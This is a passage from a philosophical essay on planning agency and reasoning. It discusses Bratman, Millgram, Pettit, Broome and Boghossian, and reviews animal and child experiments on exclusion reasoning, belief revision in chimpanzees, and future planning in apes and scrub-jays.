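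Bratman tests this with a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man has to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French, and he thinks neither value outweighs the other. He decides to stay, then decides to fight instead. Each decision expresses something he really values, so he may govern himself both times. But he has broken the connection between his earlier intention and his later action, and Bratman concludes that he governs himself less over time than if he had kept to his first decision.

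Bratman considers whether this follows from the function of intentions, which is to settle questions, and finds the argument inconclusive. The function might be to settle a question only while the person thinks the reasons strongly favour the plan, and the young man never thought they did.

Bratman therefore compares a person at different times with several people acting together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention, and each intends their detailed plans to fit. They expect to succeed if both keep to these intentions, they know that each intention depends on the other, and all this is common knowledge between them. Similarly, in January Ana intends to travel through the intention she will still have in June, and in June she intends to carry out her January decision. She also intends her later arrangements to fit her earlier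 ones. The parallel is only partial, because her thoughts in June can't affect her thoughts in January. For the same reason, Bratman doesn't treat the plan as a bargain between her earlier and later selves. The earlier Ana won't be around to respond if the later one breaks it.

If the comparison works, it supports only a modest conservatism about plans. It gives the young man some reason to keep to his first decision when the alternatives are equally good or impossible to compare. It doesn't imply that the law student should stay with criminal law if new information gives her a conclusive reason to switch.

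The reply also depends on people wanting to govern themselves. Bratman thinks that planning agents have self-governance as an end, and that this end holds the rest of their planning together like a keystone in an arch. Millgram doubts that most people care that much about governing themselves. Many enjoy stories about being swept away by passion, and many have children or take jobs that leave them little control over their time. They also rearrange their plans by phone, minute to minute.

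Millgram also sees a risk of circularity. If people should plan because planning is a means to self-governance, the argument relies on means-end reasoning, whose force Raz and Kolodny question. Bratman could appeal to the value of self-governance instead of people's desire for it, but then he would need to argue for that value. Millgram thinks the argument is stronger if it is read as claiming that the question of what it would be rational for a planning agent to do doesn't arise until the agent has a standpoint.

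Bratman sometimes limits his argument to people who care about self-governance, and this creates a further difficulty. A battalion commander who carries out someone else's orders may not be governing himself, but he is still irrational if he sets out to capture a bridge and makes no arrangements to reach it. Millgram thinks the commander must be making the same mistake as a self-governing person who neglects the means to an end. If so, self-governance can't explain why it is a mistake.

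### People who have to start again

Millgram's *Segmented Agency* questions whether a successful human life has the unity that Bratman's model describes. In Bratman's model, policies about what counts as a reason, and how much weight to give it, connect a person's decisions over many years. Bratman concludes that these policies speak for the person, so that a desire is fully someone's own if their policies support it. Millgram replies that what holds a thing together doesn't necessarily speak for it. A cover holds a book together, but the words on the cover may not match the contents. Someone might also spend years elaborating a daydream about giving away a fortune. The daydream connects their life over time, but they may not endorse it.

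He also asks where people would get a consistent set of policies. Children pick up policies from parents, friends and television, and these may conflict. A child who chooses among them must already have a point of view, which the policies were supposed to explain.

Millgram's main argument concerns how human beings survive. Other species adapt to a particular way of life over many generations, but a person can adapt to one, such as an academic career, and later move to another. He calls people serial hyperspecialisers. Plans and policies work well within each way of life because enough stays the same, but they fail when something unforeseeable happens.

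Millgram's example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s, whose policies are to follow his old supervisor's advice, ignore outlandish rumours and keep politics out of his career decisions. These are sensible policies for an academic. When the Nazis take power, he loses his post, and each policy puts him in danger. He couldn't have prepared a plan for this. Millgram concludes that people also need a way to cope when they have no suitable plan, and that a theory based only on plans and policies is at most half a theory of human agency.

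This is a stronger objection to Bratman's account of self-governance than to the claim that planning is a level, because the professor can still plan. He might decide to leave the country, then work out whom to ask for a visa, what to sell and which train to take, leaving open what he will do when he arrives. His plan is hierarchical, and he has to keep it consistent and reasonably stable, even though he has given up the policies that organised his life until then.

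## Does reasoning require beliefs about propositions?

Pettit argues that an agent can reason only if it has beliefs about propositions. He also argues, more cautiously, that creatures like us need language or other symbols to have such beliefs. These claims are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other. The first would be false if people can reason without thinking about how their premises are related, and the second would be false if, as might be the case, a chimpanzee can wonder without words whether two of its beliefs can both be true. Philosophers have argued about the first claim mostly with human examples, while experiments on apes, monkeys, a parrot and small children bear mainly on the second.

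### Operating on contents

Suppose a girl believes that platypuses lay eggs. Her teacher tells her that if platypuses lay eggs, they are not mammals, and she concludes that they are not mammals. The teacher was wrong, but the girl reasoned correctly. Broome uses these premises to ask what distinguishes reasoning from some beliefs merely causing another. He answers that in reasoning, the thinker derives the content of the new belief from the contents of the old ones. Here, the first premise is the "if" part of the second, so the girl can conclude the "then" part.

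On this account, the girl only has to think about platypuses, not about the proposition that platypuses lay eggs or her belief in it. Broome calls his account first-order and describes reasoning as operating on the contents of one's attitudes by following a rule. He rejects the higher-order view that the girl must at some stage believe that she ought to believe the conclusion, and use this as a premise.

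Pettit can reject that view too, because his linking belief is neither a premise nor a belief about what the girl ought to believe. But he thinks she needs a linking belief, whereas Broome thinks the rule can guide her without one, by setting a standard of correctness. In his 2013 book *Rationality Through Reasoning*, Broome adds that the step has to seem right to her. The cylinder robot also moves from one content to another, but its steps don't seem right or wrong to it, so Broome's reasoner falls somewhere between the robot and Pettit's waiter. However, a step may be able to seem right only to someone who has some view, however dim, about whether the conclusion follows. If so, Broome's account would include something very like a linking belief.

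Practical reasoning raises another problem for the first-order account. If Ana intends to go to Lisbon, and believes that she will go only if she buys a ticket, she may come to intend to buy one. If she merely predicted that she would go, the same contents would lead her to predict that she would buy a ticket. When she reasons, she therefore has to keep track of which attitude each content belongs to. Broome accordingly says that people operate on "marked contents", which are contents labelled with the type of attitude. The labels indicate which types of attitude Ana has, although she forms no beliefs about those attitudes.

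### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, shows that one judgment can lead to another because of its content without being a reason for it. In a case like his, whenever a gloomy man thinks he is having fun, he goes on to think that there is a great deal of suffering in the world. The man has not made an inference, even a bad one. Boghossian thinks that to infer, the man would have to take his first thought to support his second, and draw the conclusion because of this, a requirement Boghossian calls the Taking Condition.

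Boghossian bases his argument for the condition on why inference matters to the theory of knowledge. When people infer, they make the premises their reason for believing the conclusion, and this reason may be good or bad. We also hold them responsible for how well they reason. We don't hold them responsible in the same way for how well they digest food, because digestion isn't something they do. He concludes that inference is a mental action aimed at finding out what one has reason to believe.

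Most inferences don't feel like this. Someone who remembers that it rained last night simply concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian replies that the taking is tacit, like the knowledge people use to unlock a phone while thinking about something else. If the phone doesn't respond, they try to recall the steps. He extends this to children, such as a boy playing hide and seek who sees a girl's bicycle against a tree and concludes that she must be hiding behind another tree. Boghossian guesses that children acquire a rough notion of one thing following from another at about three or four, when they begin to distinguish appearance from reality, though he says he doesn't know the research.

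The Taking Condition has to avoid Carroll's regress. Boghossian holds that people enter the most basic taking states by intuition, without any earlier inference. These states can guide thought directly, just as a tennis player's intention to answer balls on her left with a backhand guides her arm without further reasoning. Since nobody can acquire a basic taking state from testimony or by inference, Boghossian regards it as similar to a belief but not a belief. His view therefore gives Pettit only partial support, because it requires a reasoner to have some attitude about what supports what, but that attitude may not be a belief about propositions.

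Boghossian excludes animals from inference in his sense. Hilary Kornblith had argued that the piping plover, a small shorebird, reasons. It feigns a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing this for an individual that has proved harmless. Kornblith says the bird combines what it sees with what it remembers on the basis of their contents. Boghossian answers that the gloomy man's thoughts are also connected by their contents. He excludes the plover because he doubts that it could have done otherwise, not because of experimental evidence. That doubt may be a good reason not to hold the plover responsible for reasoning badly, but it is little evidence about what the bird can represent.

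Wright (2012) would drop the Taking Condition, and argues for this by comparing inference with rational action. A woman who shuts the window because it is raining acts for a reason, and it would be odd to insist that she must also have judged that rain supports shutting windows. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference, and that we can understand inference without it. He does not claim that the condition is incoherent.

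Mark Richard suggests that people can be responsible for conclusions they did not actively draw. A man whose light won't go on finds himself believing that he pulled a wire loose when he changed the bulb. He didn't notice any reasoning, but he can keep the belief, reject it or check it, so we can hold him responsible for it. Boghossian replies that checking whether the belief follows is itself explicit reasoning, so even Richard's account relies on people being able to reason explicitly when they need to.

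Broome and Wright are probably right that people can make ordinary inferences without beliefs about propositions. But it is hard to see how someone could ask whether a conclusion follows from its premises without thinking about those propositions and how they are related. Pettit's level might therefore consist in the ability to check inferences rather than make them. He would call only the checking "reasoning", so part of the dispute is about how to use that word.

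### Thinking about thoughts without words

In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez accepts that animals and infants have beliefs and desires, but argues that only creatures with language can think about thoughts. Someone who thinks about a thought has to hold it in mind as an object, so the thought needs something to carry it, which Bermúdez calls its vehicle. He thinks the vehicle must be available to the thinker herself, and not only to unconscious processes in her brain. This rules out sentences in Fodor's innate language of thought as vehicles, even if they exist.

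The vehicle must also have a structure that makes the thought's relations to other thoughts visible. Bermúdez thinks pictures and maps lack this structure. A map that shows a lion by the river can guide a hunter well, but it doesn't divide into parts the way a sentence does, so it doesn't show what follows if lions by the river make the ford unsafe. He concludes that only the sentences of a public language can be vehicles for such thoughts. This is stricter than Pettit's argument, which requires a symbol to direct attention to a proposition but doesn't require its structure to reveal logical relations.

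Bermúdez applies the same argument to logic. To understand "or", a thinker has to know how the truth of "p or q" depends on the truth of p and q. That involves thinking about propositions, so it requires language. But he allows that animals could use simpler substitutes for logic. A gazelle could represent a lion as absent from the waterhole, where "absent" is the contrary of "present", without denying any proposition. It could also rely on a causal connection where a person would use "if". An animal might therefore behave much as if it were using logic, which makes Bermúdez's view hard to test.

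Robert Lurz and others have defended the possibility of wordless thoughts about thoughts. The most serious objection to Bermúdez is that noticing a conflict between sentences depends on understanding them. The waiter can see that "Nobody at table six eats meat" conflicts with "A woman at table six is eating lamb" only because he grasps their contents. The shape of the word "lamb" doesn't show that lamb is meat. Bermúdez accepts that creatures without language can grasp contents, so we need a further reason to think that they could never notice a conflict between two of them.

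Bermúdez can answer that the waiter must have both thoughts in view at once, and that grasping each one is not enough for this. This is plausible for long arguments, where people lose track unless they write things down, but less plausible for two simple thoughts that someone has to keep in mind for only a few seconds.

In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with brain damage who had severe difficulty using grammar to understand or produce sentences. He could still work out what a person with a false belief would expect, and he did well on tests of causal reasoning. This suggests that an adult can think about someone else's beliefs without forming sentences. However, he had spoken normally for most of his life, so he might have needed language to acquire this ability.

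### What the Generality Constraint would show

Before asking whether an animal thinks about its beliefs, we can ask whether those beliefs have parts. Under the Generality Constraint, which Gareth Evans proposed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. A chimpanzee that can think that the apple is in the box and that the stone is under the bucket should therefore be able to think that the stone is in the box. If it never could, its supposed belief about the stone would look more like a single response to a whole situation.

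A 2003 study by Thore Bergman and colleagues suggests that baboons can recombine at least some contents, because they apparently took two familiar individuals to stand in a new relation. The researchers played recordings that made it sound as if a lower-ranking female was threatening a higher-ranking one. Baboons responded more strongly to these rank reversals than to sequences that fitted the known ranks, and most strongly when the two females came from different families. This difference between the two kinds of reversal counts against the simpler explanation that any unfamiliar sequence of calls surprises baboons, since a reversal within a family is unfamiliar too.

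It is less clear how much recombination Evans's constraint should require. People can think about the number seven and about sleeping, but they have trouble making sense of the thought that the number seven is asleep. Peter Carruthers defends a weaker version, which requires a thinker to be able to recombine only some of its concepts, and argues that even honeybees satisfy it.

An animal could satisfy the constraint without having beliefs about propositions, because recombined beliefs about apples and boxes are still about apples and boxes. Failing the constraint would be more informative, because an animal that could not separate the parts of a belief would be unlikely to work out why that belief conflicted with another.

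### Finding food by exclusion

A story attributed to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus describes a dog that chases its prey to a three-way fork in the road. The dog sniffs two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. It seems to reason that the prey took one of the three roads and didn't take either of the first two, so it took the third. With two options, this pattern is called a disjunctive syllogism: A or B, not A, therefore B.

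Josep Call tested a simpler form of it in 2004 with 30 apes (12 chimpanzees, 8 gorillas, 6 orangutans and 4 bonobos). He hid food in one of two cups, then either showed the apes the inside of one or both cups or shook them. When the apes saw or heard only that one cup was empty, they as a group chose the other. In the shaking trials, they had to treat silence as a sign that the cup held no food. Control tests indicated that the apes were not simply attracted to noisy cups and had not learned to use the sounds during the experiment.

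These controls make a learned association with sounds unlikely, but the choice could still have a simpler explanation. An ape could avoid the empty cup and take whatever was left. It would not need to represent that the food must be in one cup or the other, or conclude that it was certainly in the second.

In 2016, Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey addressed this question by testing children between two and a half and five years old with four cups. An experimenter hid one sticker in each of two pairs of cups, without letting the children see which cup in each pair held it, and then showed them that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair had to contain a sticker, while each cup in the second pair had an even chance of containing one. A child who avoided the empty cup and picked one of the other three at random would choose the cup that was certain to have a sticker a third of the time. Children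 of three and older chose it more often than chance would predict, but those of two and a half did not.

The design rules out the explanation that children merely avoid the empty cup. But a child might avoid it and also prefer the pair that the experimenter has just touched. Shalini Gautam, Thomas Suddendorf and Jonathan Redshaw later addressed this possibility by visibly taking a sticker out of one cup. Each pair had held only one sticker, so the other cup in that pair had to be empty too, and the right choice was in the untouched pair. Older children could also do this version, so a preference for the touched pair can't explain their success.

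Animals have also passed the four-cup task. In 2021, Stephen Ferrigno, Yiyun Huang and Jessica Cantlon reported that olive baboons chose the cup paired with the empty one. Irene Pepperberg and colleagues, including Mody and Carey, reported in 2019 that a grey parrot called Griffin did so more reliably than five-year-old children.

An animal that is tested repeatedly could learn by association to choose the cup next to the empty one. Using four cups does not by itself exclude this explanation for either the baboons or the parrot. Rewards would reinforce the rule only weakly, since an animal that picks at random among the three remaining cups still finds food on two trials out of three, but they could have some effect over many trials. Pepperberg and colleagues ran control tests that ruled out this explanation for Griffin. However, he was a single bird with long training in English labels,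 so his success can't show what parrots do without symbols.

An explanation based on graded confidence is harder to exclude. In a 2009 discussion of Chrysippus's dog, Michael Rescorla argued that an animal could succeed with a mental map that assigns a probability to each place. In the four-cup task, each pair of cups hides one piece of food, so every cup starts at 50 percent. When one cup is found empty, its partner rises to 100 percent and the other two stay at 50, so the animal should choose the partner. The animal has to represent that each pair shares one piece of food, but it doesn't need the concepts "or" and "not", or any belief about a proposition. None of the designs excludes this explanation. They show that some animals and young children can keep track of how two possibilities depend on each other, which requires more than avoiding an empty cup but less than reasoning in Pettit's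 sense.

### Knowing when one remembers

An animal might also represent something about its own mind. Robert Hampton tested this in 2001 with two rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw an image on a screen, waited, and then chose whether to take a test in which it had to pick out that image from several. It made this choice before seeing the test. If it took the test, it earned a peanut for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it declined, it received an ordinary food pellet, which it liked less than a peanut. On some trials, the monkey had to take the test.

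The monkeys were more accurate when they chose to take the test than when they had no choice, as one would expect if they declined when they had forgotten. They also tended to decline more often after long delays and when Hampton showed them no image to remember. One monkey met all of Hampton's criteria, and the other met all but one.

The monkeys had to choose whether to take the test before they saw the test images, so they could not have been responding to how hard the test looked. Hampton also ran trials to exclude other cues from the surroundings or the monkey's own behaviour. But the monkeys could have used the strength of the memory. A weak memory, or an accompanying feeling of uncertainty, could make declining the test more attractive without any belief about remembering. The design does not exclude this, and Hampton claimed only that the monkeys could detect whether a memory was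 present, in a way functionally similar to human conscious memory.

Even the richest interpretation would not attribute to the monkeys the kind of thought Pettit thinks reasoning requires, because "I remember the picture" is about the thinker, not about how propositions are related.

### Chimpanzees whose evidence turns out to be bad

The experiments that come closest to testing Pettit's claims examine why an animal gives up a belief. Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues published them in *Science* in 2025. They ran five experiments with chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. Each included between 15 and 23 animals, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. The chimpanzees looked for food hidden in boxes. They chose a box after one clue, then received another clue and could change their minds. According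 to ScienceAlert, seeing the food was strong evidence, while hearing a rattle or seeing a few crumbs was weak evidence.

In the first two experiments, the clues pointed to different boxes. The chimpanzees tended to switch if the weak clue came first and stay if the strong clue came first. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two experiments of this design with 15 chimpanzees. In both, the difference between the two orders was far larger than chance would usually produce (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52, each with p < .001). This rules out a habit of following the latest clue, which would have made the chimpanzees switch equally often in both orders. The results could still be explained by a fixed preference for boxes where they have seen food over boxes that rattle, or by a level of confidence that rises more with one clue than the other.

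The third experiment added a box with no clue and then removed the box with the strong clue. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue, so they had kept track of the weaker option, though confidence in each separate box would be enough to do this.

The fourth experiment compared repeated information with new information. An experimenter either shook a box a second time or let the chimpanzee hear another piece of food drop in. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often after the new information, which rules out the explanation that they simply counted the sounds from each box. But, as the press reports describe it, the second piece also added to the food in the box, so a chimpanzee that preferred two pieces to one would behave in the same way.

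In the fifth experiment, the researchers undermined the first clue without giving any new evidence about the other box. Philosophers call information that undermines a clue in this way an undercutting defeater. If a man believes a wall is red because it looks red, and then learns that a red light is shining on it, he has no evidence that the wall is another colour, but he has lost his reason to think it is red.

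*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* describes this design with 22 animals. Some chimpanzees heard a box rattle and chose it. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In the visual version, chimpanzees saw what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a clear screen that left the original evidence intact. The chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often when their evidence had been undermined (χ² = 16.27, p < .001). The effect did not depend significantly on whether the evidence was seen or heard (p = .743).

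Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that responding reflectively to reasons means being aware of why one holds a belief, and that the fifth experiment is evidence that chimpanzees can do this. Engelmann says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the chimpanzees' behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection.

The leaf and the clear screen rule out the possibility that the chimpanzees switched merely because the experimenter had revealed something, or because any interruption made them uncertain. But a chimpanzee that has learned to associate stones with an absence of food may switch when it sees a stone and not when it sees a leaf. The controls do not rule this out, because only the undermining trials involved a stone. Similarly, a chimpanzee shown the picture could recognise that the apple it saw was on the screen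 and not in the box. It would then have changed its belief about the apple without thinking about its evidence.

Graded confidence about ordinary objects can also produce the whole pattern. Suppose a piece of apple is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, each box has a separate one in ten chance of containing a stone, and a shaken box rattles if it contains either. Out of 100 occasions, the first box will contain the apple on 50 and only a stone on 5. It will therefore rattle on 55 occasions when shaken, so after hearing a rattle the chimpanzee should be about 91 percent confident (50 out of 55) that the apple is in that box. If the experimenter then takes out a stone, the stone explains the noise, and confidence should fall back to 50 percent. Even slight evidence for the other box would now make the chimpanzee switch. If the experimenter takes out a silent leaf instead, confidence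 should stay at 91 percent.

To do this, a chimpanzee needs beliefs about stones and leaves, namely that stones rattle and leaves don't. It doesn't need the further belief that "the box rattled" no longer supports "the apple is in the box". The experiment therefore gives good evidence that chimpanzees revise beliefs flexibly and rationally, perhaps by reasoning about causes, but it does not show that they have beliefs about propositions. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, considers the behaviour too complex to be explained by simple emotional responses, but told Scientific American that it is unclear how animals without language could represent propositions. He suggests they may think mainly in pictures.

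The conference abstract reports a further experiment in which 22 chimpanzees saw a competitor choose the opposite box. The chimpanzees could tell whether the competitor had evidence, even when they couldn't see that evidence themselves. They changed their minds more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than in the reverse case (z = 2.02, p = .043). This might be because chimpanzees consider what others know, but the comparison changes both animals' evidence at once. A chimpanzee that ignored its competitor could produce the same difference if it was less committed to a guess than to a choice based on evidence. The p-value is also only just below the usual threshold of .05.

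The researchers think some differences between chimpanzees and people remain. Schleihauf suggests that people are special because they give and ask for reasons, which is close to Pettit's later view that reasoning developed from conversation. The team is now repeating the study with capuchins, baboons, rhesus macaques, toddlers and older children. Comparing toddlers with older children could show whether responses to undermined evidence change as language develops, although many other abilities develop at the same time.

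### Results that would count for or against Pettit

Pettit's first claim would be seriously weakened if an agent deliberately corrected its beliefs but could not represent relations between propositions. Young children are good candidates because researchers can test the two abilities separately. Suppose three-year-olds who learned two conflicting things gave up some playing time to go back and check one of their sources. Suppose also that they did this with toys, animals and people alike, before any mistake had harmed them, and did not do it when they were equally unsure of two things that were consistent. If the same children failed every fair test, in words or pictures, of whether two situations could both be real, they would be doing what the waiter does without the beliefs Pettit thinks it requires. An ape that checked its beliefs and could represent such relations would count only against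 the claim that beliefs about propositions need language.

Pettit's view would gain support if symbols gave an animal an ability that practice without them did not. In a similar case, Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen reported in 1997 that chimpanzees with experience of tokens for "same" and "different" could match one pair of identical objects with another pair. Chimpanzees without such experience had failed at similar tasks. Baboons have since learned a version of the task without tokens, but only a minority succeeded, and they needed thousands of trials.

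Researchers could use pairs of pictures to teach one group of chimpanzees tokens for "fits" and "conflicts", and give a second group equal practice with the same pictures but no tokens. Both groups would already change their minds when a stone came out of a rattling box. Suppose that after the training, only the first group began to look for conflicts among things they had learned on separate occasions, and checked the source when they found one. Better weighing of evidence would not explain this difference. The result would support Pettit's view that beliefs about propositions add a new capacity, and that symbols help make them possible.

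## Does planning require intentions, and which creatures plan?

In Bratman's theory, Ana first decides to go to Lisbon and then works out how to get there. Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, describes planning without any such decision. If that description is correct, a creature could plan without reaching Bratman's level. This affects how we should interpret experiments on apes, birds and people, because a creature that prepares for tomorrow may not have committed itself to anything.

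### Planning as simulation

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions and observes their outcomes. When an outcome is better or worse than predicted, the agent changes its estimate of the action's value. A model-based agent also learns how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another, so it can simulate a series of actions before taking any of them.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), proposes that planning simply is this kind of simulation. The ESPP programme lists a talk by David Barack and Daniel Burnston with almost the same title.

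Suppose a berry gatherer has to choose between two paths in thick fog. One path usually leads to a poor valley, where the chance of finding ripe berries is 0.2, and the other usually leads to a rich valley, where it is 0.8. Path A leads to the poor valley with probability 0.7 and to the rich one with probability 0.3. Path B reverses these probabilities. The gatherer can work out what each path is worth:

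- Path A: (0.7 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.38
- Path B: (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.62

It therefore takes path B. Psychologists use two-stage choices like this to test whether someone is simulating. Suppose the gatherer once takes path A, happens to reach the rich valley, and finds berries. An agent that just repeats what worked will now be keener on path A. An agent with a model will instead raise its estimate of the rich valley, perhaps to 0.9. This raises path A's value to 0.41 and path B's to 0.69, so the agent becomes keener on path B, even though it took path A. According to Barack and Burnston, people's first choices in such tasks often reflect how likely each option is to lead to each second stage.

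They argue that this conflicts with Bratman's claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it makes people switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The gatherer values each path by where it might lead, so it chooses the means and the end together rather than first adopting the end of reaching the rich valley and then looking for a path. If it forms an intention at all, it does so during planning, not beforehand.

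Part of this disagreement is about words, since what Barack and Burnston call planning includes what Bratman calls deliberation. Bratman can also accept that people consider means before they choose an end. Ana might have ruled out Lisbon if she had thought she couldn't afford the flight. He only needs to claim that once she has decided to go, she thinks about how and no longer about whether. A single simulation can't explain this, because Ana plans her trip over five months.

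### Keeping the result of a simulation

Bratman can reply that Ana has limited resources, so she can't rerun the simulation at every step. She has to keep some of her conclusions and build on them.

A reinforcement learning agent can store the series of actions that came out best, or estimate whether more simulation would be worth the time. It can also treat a series of actions, such as walking to the airport, as a single "option". An agent that always finishes an option it has started has made something like a small commitment, but a programmer can also let it abandon an option as soon as another looks better.

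In simulated agents, commitment has both a drawback and a benefit. When a problem is small enough to calculate the best policy, programs with a belief-desire-intention design do worse than programs that calculate it. But they can also handle problems too large for that calculation, and can then do better than programs that approximate the best policy.

A stored decision also helps when two valleys are equally good. A gatherer that picks one at random each time it runs the simulation will pick the same valley three times in a row in only one case out of four. It could avoid switching by leaving its basket in the east valley, which would make that valley the better choice from then on. The basket would then partly replace an intention, although the gatherer would still have to stick to its choice until it reached the valley and left the basket there.

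Thor Grünbaum discusses a harder case in *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026), an abstract for the same conference. Someone has to do something unpleasant before Friday and can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, but the risk of never doing it grows. Grünbaum cites psychological research suggesting that people can plan to do such a task early in the week and then do it.

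Suppose the task is a phone call, and Ana will lose 100 units if she never makes it. Waiting from Monday to Tuesday adds 2 percentage points to the risk that she never calls, and waiting from Tuesday to Wednesday adds another 4. On Sunday, the call seems equally unpleasant on any day, so she decides to call on Monday, when the risk is lowest. But on Monday, calling that day feels 3 units worse than calling the next day, and waiting adds an expected loss of only 2 units. An agent that decides afresh each day will therefore wait until Tuesday and call then, because waiting another day would add an expected loss of 4 units. If Ana keeps to her Sunday decision, she will call on Monday, even though waiting looks slightly better at that point.

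Grünbaum considers three ways reinforcement learning might explain why Ana calls on Monday. The first is that her choice reveals what she prefers, so calling wasn't burdensome compared with her other options. The second is that she calculates the growing risk and adopts a policy that lets her act early. The third is that she simulates the early call, which may help her combine the steps into a single unit. He finds none satisfactory because they treat every decision as a decision about what to do next. They also limit memory to facts and past events, but an intention requires remembering a future action and the commitment to it.

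He has a good case against the first explanation, which would make it impossible by definition to resist temptation. The second is harder to dismiss. Ana would call on Monday if she had a policy of making unpleasant calls at the first opportunity and didn't reconsider it each time. But that is very close to what Bratman means by a policy, so reinforcement learning would explain her commitment by giving her something that works like an intention. An agent can therefore simulate the future without intentions, but it seems to need something like them to plan over a long period and keep to its conclusions.

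### Present needs and future needs

Research on animals has mostly concerned a different distinction, between immediate planning, which serves present needs, and anticipatory planning, which deals with needs that have not yet arisen. Gulz (1991), in *The Planning of Action as a Cognitive and Biological Phenomenon*, introduces it with two friends on the last day of their holiday. Irene is hungry and wants to take a bus to a village known for its seafood. Anita isn't tired, but she knows they have to get up at six and says she will be tired tomorrow. She also wants to save their money in case they need a cabin on the boat. Irene's plan to go to a restaurant is immediate because it serves the desires she has now, while Anita is anticipating later needs.

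The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, named after the psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler, is that only humans can act for the sake of a need they don't currently have. To test it, researchers have to find an animal that prepares for such a need. A cat waiting by a mouse hole, an example from Science News' *Bird Plans*, doesn't qualify because it is already hunting. A young squirrel that buries nuts by instinct doesn't qualify either, because it hasn't yet experienced a winter and need not be thinking about one.

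Anticipating a need is different from making a commitment. Ana may want to see her brother as much in January as she will in June, but in January she still forms an intention about June. Conversely, a bird could store food tonight because it expects to be hungry tomorrow, without deciding what it will do tomorrow.

### Apes that save tools

Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, tested whether bonobos and orangutans would keep a tool they needed later. According to Scientific American, they trained five apes of each species to use a tool to get fruit from an apparatus. They then blocked access to the fruit and let the apes take tools, only some of which were suitable. An ape had to carry its tool to a waiting room and bring it back an hour later. Meanwhile, the experimenters removed whatever it had left behind, so it could not correct its choice.

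Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* reports that the apes came back with a suitable tool and got the fruit within five minutes about 30 percent of the time. That isn't very reliable, but an ape choosing at random would pick a suitable tool only a quarter of the time, and it also had to remember to bring it. An orangutan called Dokana brought a suitable tool on 15 of her 16 trials. When the researchers extended the delay to 14 hours, she succeeded on 7 of 11 trials, and a bonobo called Kuno succeeded on 8 of 12.

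In a third experiment, the apes needed a hook, and they succeeded even though they couldn't see the apparatus when they chose the tool. This counts against the idea that seeing the apparatus simply prompted them to pick up the matching tool. A fourth experiment rewarded new apes for bringing back the hook but gave them no task to use it on. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that two apes never brought the tool and two others seldom did. Mulcahy and Call took this as evidence that the earlier apes had planned to use their tools and had not just learned that carrying them led to food.

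In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) objects that the apes in the fourth experiment had less opportunity to learn this. They never used the hook to get the reward, and more time passed between picking it up and being fed, so the connection was less clear. The apes in all four experiments also presumably liked fruit both when they took the tool and when they came back. The results therefore suggest that the apes prepared for a future opportunity, but not that they anticipated a need they didn't have yet.

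Researchers have also tested whether apes look ahead by letting them exchange tokens for food. Dufour and Sterck found that chimpanzees did not save tokens to exchange an hour later. Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, repeated the study and got different results, but could not tell what strategy the apes had used. *Bonobos and orangutans, but not chimpanzees, flexibly plan for the future* (2014) reported that three apes brought tokens back more often when they would be able to exchange them, which is evidence against a general habit of carrying tokens around.

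### Jays that store tomorrow's breakfast

*Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (Raby, Alexis, Dickinson and colleagues, 2007) tested whether the birds, which hide food and retrieve it later, could prepare for the next day's hunger. Eight jays spent alternate mornings in two compartments, one with breakfast and one without, and could eat freely for the rest of the day. On the sixth day, according to Mongabay's *Birds plan for the future* (2007), the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole pine nuts in the evening. The jays consistently stored most of the nuts in the compartment where they had received no breakfast.

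The birds had not had a chance to store nuts there before, so they could not have learned to do so through rewards. But they might have stored food in that compartment simply because they associated it with hunger. A second experiment, described in Science News Explores' *A meal plan for birds*, makes this less likely. The jays learned that one room offered peanuts for breakfast and the other offered pellets. When the researchers later gave them both foods in the evening, the jays stored more peanuts in the pellet room and more pellets in the peanut room. Hunger can't explain this, since they got breakfast in both rooms. A tendency to spread each food around might explain it, but would not explain the first experiment.

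Raby and colleagues conclude that scrub-jays plan for tomorrow "without reference to their current motivational state" (quoted in Bownds, 2007, *Planning for the future is not uniquely human, Scrub Jays do it!*). Other experiments support this by separating what a bird wants now from what it will want later. A bird that has just eaten a lot of one food temporarily prefers another, yet both scrub-jays and Eurasian jays have stored food that they would want later, even when they had just eaten their fill of it.

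The comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth told Science News that the breakfast study was the first to unambiguously meet the criteria for planning in any animal. This makes the jays a better counterexample to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis than the apes are. Sceptics reply that scrub-jays may have a specialised ability that works only for storing food. If so, they can still prepare for a need they don't currently have, but we could not infer that they can do so in other areas of life.

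### Ravens that use tools and barter

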